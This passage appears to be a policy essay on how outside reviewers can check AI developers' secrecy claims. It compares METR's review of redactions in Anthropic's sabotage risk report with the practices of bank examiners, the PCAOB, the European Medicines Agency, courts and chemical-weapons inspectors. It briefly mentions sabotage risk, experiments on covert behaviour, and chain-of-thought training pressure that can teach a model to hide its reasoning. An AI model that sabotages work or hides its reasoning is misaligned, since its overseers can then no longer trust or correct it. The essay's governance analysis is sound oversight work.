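- **Limits on changing sides.** A senior examiner who has spent enough time on one bank cannot take paid work there for a year after leaving the regulator.

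Anthropic can refuse requests for records from METR's team at the company, or end the arrangement. METR cannot fine Anthropic or delay a model's release. If one of the evaluators is discussing a job with Anthropic, only METR's own policy governs how that is handled.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that bank supervision also took a long time to develop, and that embedded evaluators might teach legislators what an AI examiner would need to see. That is a reasonable argument for the arrangement as an experiment, but METR is still not a supervisor. If the experiment goes well, companies may use it to argue that no law is necessary.

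Legal power also does not guarantee that examiners will be tough. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to change a critical finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest, which the New York Fed denied. Goldman had no power to fire Segarra, but an examiner's superiors can have their own reasons to avoid confronting a bank.

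METR has more freedom to publish its findings than a bank examiner. Examination reports belong to the regulator, and neither the examiner nor the bank may normally publish them. Depositors cannot look up the overall grade that examiners give their bank. Regulators generally publish formal enforcement orders, but they settle many problems without one. METR, by contrast, could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic and tell readers how much evidence the company had removed.

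One reason to keep bank examination grades secret is that news of a poor grade could start a run and destroy a bank that might otherwise have recovered. An AI model does not collapse when its users learn of a flaw, although criminals may exploit the flaw before the developer fixes it. The argument for keeping examination results permanently secret is therefore weaker for AI, at least where publication would not help an attacker or a competitor.

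Like bank supervisors, the Commission can compel access under the AI Act but must keep much of what it learns confidential. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows why such powers may not reassure outsiders. Supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at comparable banks, but the Federal Reserve did not publish this until seven weeks later.

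## Ways to check a claim of secrecy

Supervisors could eventually publish what had gone wrong at Silicon Valley Bank because they already held the records. An AI developer, by contrast, usually decides alone what to redact from a report, and it benefits from treating bad news as secret. Even an honest company would tend to redact too much, because its executives will blame its lawyers for a leak but hardly ever for an unnecessary redaction.

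An outside reviewer can read the redacted text in confidence and judge whether it needs to be secret. The reviewer also needs to check whether the full text supports the report's conclusion, because a paragraph that reveals a real trade secret may also contain the only evidence that a model is safe.

### METR's review of five redactions

In early 2026 Anthropic let METR read its full report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, including five passages that it was removing from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the redactions on four criteria:

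1. Scope: what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
3. Balance: whether the redactions were a reasonable compromise between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether anything removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety". METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that the label on the fifth should also have mentioned operational security. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. However, Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage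 with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

The complaint about labels matters because California's SB 53 treats trade secrets differently from information that is only commercially sensitive. A reviewer who has read the passage can tell which kind it contains.

METR first used the four criteria in 2025, when Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the redactions in a pilot report about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had removed details of how it filtered training data, how it trained its models and how they differed from one generation to the next. METR thought the redactions were reasonable, but some of the removed details mattered to its own assessment. These were about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

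METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. Anthropic did so in the final public version, disclosing that METR had received an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Readers then knew what kind of evidence the argument used, but not the figure. METR could confirm that Anthropic had a figure and that it fitted the argument, but could not directly verify it and had to trust Anthropic that it was right.

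In both reviews, METR could criticise a redaction but not reverse it. In 2026 Anthropic could also veto the review itself, so METR would have needed the company's permission to write that a redaction was hiding a bad result. The only change METR reported making for confidentiality was rewording one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model.

A more basic weakness is that a review of redactions covers only what the developer has marked as redacted. Anthropic told METR several things in private correspondence that the public report neither included nor marked as redacted, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published them. For example, Anthropic said that one of its experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the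 model's ability to act covertly and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

A developer can avoid redactions by leaving its secrets out of the text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked for comment on any specific redactions, but the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal tests of AI research ability.

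Reviewers need to be able to ask about missing information. In the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic at first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

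Anthropic has since taken a small step away from choosing its own reviewers. It had earlier promised outside reviewers "unredacted or minimally-redacted access" to its risk reports, according to the website AI for Less Suffering. In April 2026 it changed its safety policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and he thought it should do so next time. The trust is less exposed to commercial pressure than the executives, but it is still part of Anthropic's own governance and has no stated power to overrule a redaction.

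### Twelve months to fix the problem

A rule for American accounting firms makes some secrecy temporary. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It publishes the serious deficiencies it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients. At first it withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality control, such as poor training or weak supervision. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the board makes these criticisms public if the firm does not address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

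The firm must therefore fix the problem to keep it secret. The law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, also requires the inspection report to be sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and state regulators, so officials can learn of a fault that is kept from the public.

The board does carry out its threat to publish. In 2011 it published withheld criticisms of Deloitte, the first of the four largest firms to which this happened, and on 1 September 2026 it released further parts of two older reports (PCAOB, 2026). But publication can take much longer than "12 months". Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year* (2025) describes problems from 2021 inspections that were not made public until February 2025. The process can drag on while a firm negotiates over its repairs. The board had now found such problems at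 both firms four times in a row, so the prospect of publicity evidently did not deter them enough.

Outsiders also cannot check how lenient the board is. The PCAOB acknowledges in its guidance that the law gives it "substantial discretion" in deciding whether a firm has done enough, and its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains that the board does not comment on the process for any particular firm. If a criticism is never published, the firm may have solved the problem or the board may have been lenient.

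CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, which the post calculates would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. The firms may have improved, but the SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and firms can challenge draft findings in private, first before the board and then before the SEC.

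The post acknowledges that its suspicion of political interference is speculative. The law keeps those challenges confidential, so even if the regulator did nothing wrong, it might be unable to prove it. The companies that hire the auditors can ask to see the draft findings, and Congress could probably demand them, but ordinary investors have no way to check.

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has been more successful in getting access when refusing it had serious consequences. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the board from inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law banning trading in a company's shares if the board remained unable to inspect its auditor. In December 2022 the board announced that it had full access for the first time. It found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits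 it examined.

### Line-by-line review of drug trials

The European Medicines Agency reviews redactions before publication. A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the European Union must give the agency long reports on its clinical trials. Under a policy that the agency adopted in 2014, known as Policy 0070, it publishes those reports as follows:

1. The company marks each passage that it considers commercially confidential and justifies each one in a table.
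2. The agency, which already has the full report, accepts or rejects each redaction or asks for a better reason.
3. If the company still objects, it can ask an EU court to stop publication.
4. The agency publishes the report. Anyone who registers can read it on screen, and people who identify themselves and agree to use it only for non-commercial research can download it.

The agency presumes that trial results are generally not commercially confidential. A company that wants to redact a passage must explain what harm publishing it would do, and a competitor's interest in the passage is not enough. In the first year, by its own count, the agency accepted only about a quarter of the commercial redactions companies proposed. About 0.01% of the roughly 1.3 million pages it published contained a commercial redaction.

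Those figures are the best available evidence that companies claim too much secrecy when they judge for themselves. The problem may be a little smaller than they suggest, since a company that expects some refusals has a reason to ask for more than it needs. In 2020, the EU's highest court also refused to presume that trial reports are confidential, after PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the agency from releasing a whole report to someone who had requested it.

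The review takes a lot of work, and the agency stopped doing most of it for almost five years. It suspended publication in late 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed in September 2023. Covid-19 medicines were an exception. Nobody repealed the policy during that time, but most new trial reports went unpublished.

### A judge who reads the documents

A court can check a claim of secrecy by having a judge read the disputed document in private, which is called *in camera* inspection. The US Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, allows a judge to do this when an agency refuses a request. The judge considers the matter afresh, and the agency has to justify its refusal. Courts also commonly require the agency to list what it has withheld, with a reason for each item, so that the requester can challenge the refusal without seeing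 the documents.

A judge does not have to read the withheld document, and often relies on the agency's sworn explanation. *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) illustrates the risk. An American B-29 bomber crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians who died sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it without any judge reading it. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. A federal appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005. It found that the government's claim was not a fraud, because information about the bomber itself might have been sensitive at the time. A judge who had read the report in 1953 might have found a way to release the part about maintenance.

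A judge could inspect every page and still approve almost any redaction by an AI developer under a test like the one the Supreme Court adopted in 2019. The Court ruled that agencies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm in order to withhold business information. It can be enough that the company normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private.

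### Inspecting a site without learning its secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections of sites where the owner cannot safely show everything, such as a military base or an ordinary factory with valuable recipes. Any member country that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The host country must let inspectors in, but under the convention's "managed access" rules, it can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to whether a banned substance is present, and ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching them all.

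A host that withholds part of the site must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. The inspectors must also state in their final report how much access and cooperation they received, so the host cannot hide that it withheld too much.

No country is known to have demanded a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so managed access remains untested in the situation it was designed for. Governments may hold back because they fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The United States also weakened the system when it joined, by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. And managed access applies only to sites that somebody has identified, so its rules on what a host may cover are of little use if the host never discloses the site. After Syria joined in 2013, inspectors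 spent years questioning gaps in its declaration of its chemical weapons without getting satisfactory answers.

### How the designs differ

| Design | Who sees everything | Who rules on secrecy | When secrecy lapses | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report | METR, but only what is in the report | Anthropic | No set date | Criticism, if Anthropic allows METR to publish it |
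| PCAOB | The board's inspectors | The board, with possible review by the SEC | After 12 months, if the firm has not fixed the fault | A firm that blocks inspection can lose the right to audit listed companies |
| European Medicines Agency | The agency | The agency, unless a court intervenes | On publication, except for redactions it accepts | A company that withholds trial data cannot sell the medicine |
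| Judge's inspection | The judge | The judge, subject to appeal | When the court orders release | Losing the case, or punishment for contempt |
| Managed access | Nobody outside the host country | The host, within the convention's limits | No set date | An unfavourable report and pressure from other members |

An AI company that claims secrecy also decides whether the claim is valid, and it could prevent the reviewer from publishing a complaint. A country that hosts inspectors has similar control over what they see, but it cannot stop them from reporting that it was uncooperative.

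### Trying the designs on a report about research speed

Suppose an evaluator reports that a developer is improving its models twice as fast as before, and that nothing obvious will slow it down in the coming year. The developer removes 20 passages from the report, as Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's November assessment. Some name the training methods that helped most. Others state that the developer's methods became 3.4 times as efficient in a year, describe what is holding the research back, or criticise how the developer measures its progress.

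The PCAOB's rule would work well for the criticism. The developer could keep the criticism private for a year while it built a better measure, and the evaluator would publish it if the developer did nothing. But copying the rule exactly would leave the efficiency figure secret, because fast progress is not a fault that the developer can fix. A broader version could make every redaction lapse after 12 months unless the developer showed that the information was still valuable. Methods that rivals had discovered and published by then would be disclosed. However, the warning about fast progress would arrive late. If the developer is moving twice as fast, it would make as much progress in those 12 months as it previously made in two years.

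A reviewer following the European Medicines Agency's procedure would consider each of the 20 passages separately. The reviewer would probably keep the names of the methods secret, but might reject the redaction of "3.4 times" or let the developer replace it with "between three and four times". Readers could then judge whether that gain is consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. To do this well, the reviewer would need to know what a competitor could work out from each number. Few people know that, and many of them have worked for a developer. The reviewer would also need the legal right to publish even if the developer objected, which METR did not have.

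A judge could examine the passages with help from a neutral expert, but only if someone, such as the attorney general in Illinois, had a legal right to bring the case. The judge would decide only whether the redactions were lawful. If all 20 were, the public would be no better able to check the claim about speed. Courts are slow and know little about AI research, so a judge would be better suited to appeals over a few disputed passages than to the original review.

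Managed access would address the conclusion more directly. If the developer ran 40 research projects during the year, inspectors could choose eight at random and see how much computing power each one used and how much it improved the model, with the names of the methods redacted. If the records of ten projects contradicted the developer's figures, the inspectors would have about a 92% chance of picking at least one. They could then tell the public whether the records supported the claim and how much the developer had redacted. This assumes that the list of 40 is complete. Readers would still have to rely on the inspectors' word, as they now rely on METR's, but they would have more reason to believe that the developer had not picked the evidence.

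For this report, line-by-line review seems the most useful, because readers are mainly missing a few totals, which the developer could publish as rounded figures. Inspection is better suited to the analysis of what is slowing the research, because even a summary of that analysis might help a competitor.

### An overseer for AI auditors

All of these designs need someone competent and trustworthy to examine the secrets. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions until a permanent body existed to do it.

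The proposed body would resemble the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would be a nonprofit that sets standards for AI auditors, subject to final government approval. It would inspect the auditors' work, partly by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could fine auditors or take away their credentials. Because it would be outside the civil service, it could pay enough to compete for staff with the companies whose auditors it oversees.

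Brundage and colleagues also propose a tiered accreditation programme. Everyone accredited would know the basics of AI systems, auditing and ethics, and specialists could earn further endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or alignment. Academics could train for accreditation and do audits alongside their research. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work as part of a team.

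Accreditation would help test claims of secrecy as well as improve quality. A developer that refuses to show its training records to an unknown evaluator may have a valid security concern. It would find it harder to justify refusing an accredited evaluator, who would lose their career by leaking the records. A credential shows what an evaluator knows and has promised, but it cannot show that they will confront a powerful client. The PCAOB criticised Deloitte and Grant Thornton four times in a row, even though both firms had many qualified accountants.

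Cost is the easiest objection to answer. The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, but it oversees a far larger industry. If ten AI developers each bought one $1 million audit a year and the overseer repeated one in five at the same price, the repeats would cost $2 million a year, plus the overseer's permanent staff. The shortage of people is more serious, since anyone who inspects auditors is not available to do audits. Accreditation could also hurt small evaluators. A large accounting firm can easily handle the paperwork, but a group of four virologists might give up leading its own assessments and become a subcontractor.

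To prevent capture, Brundage and colleagues would give many of the board's seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, draw money from several sources, and let several governments appoint and remove members. The last idea would probably run into legal trouble in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the PCAOB's members had too much protection from removal by officials who answer to the president. A board that foreign governments helped to choose would be even harder to defend if it could punish American firms. Given the doubts about the 2025 inspection results, another precaution would be to publish every finding that the board removes from its inspectors' drafts, along with the reason for removing it, but with any real secrets redacted.

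An overseer could also leak secrets, as happened at the PCAOB. KPMG hired some of the board's former employees and, with help from someone still at the board, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal exams. AI developers would worry about leaks of training methods as well as inspection lists. An overseer could reduce that risk by reading sensitive records on the developer's premises and keeping only its conclusions, but it would then have less evidence to show if anyone challenged those conclusions.

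Speed may be the hardest problem. Brundage and colleagues note that formal standards can take years to update while AI changes within months, and that an overseer with legal powers would take time to create. They suggest keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change. Meanwhile, companies, charities, investors and insurers would pay for public reports, at least every three months, on how many audits are taking place and how good they are. A developer could wait out the pressure from such reports, and some of the proposed funders have an interest in a favourable one.

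Arbitration could start much sooner, because it needs only a contract. A developer and an evaluator could name an arbitrator before the work begins, show that person any disputed redaction, and accept a ruling within ten working days. If Anthropic and METR had done this in November, an arbitrator could have decided whether a rounded figure would have helped a competitor. The developer would have to agree to both the arbitration and the arbitrator, so a company with something to hide could decline. But it would have to explain why it would not let even one person of its own choosing, bound to secrecy, check its reasons.
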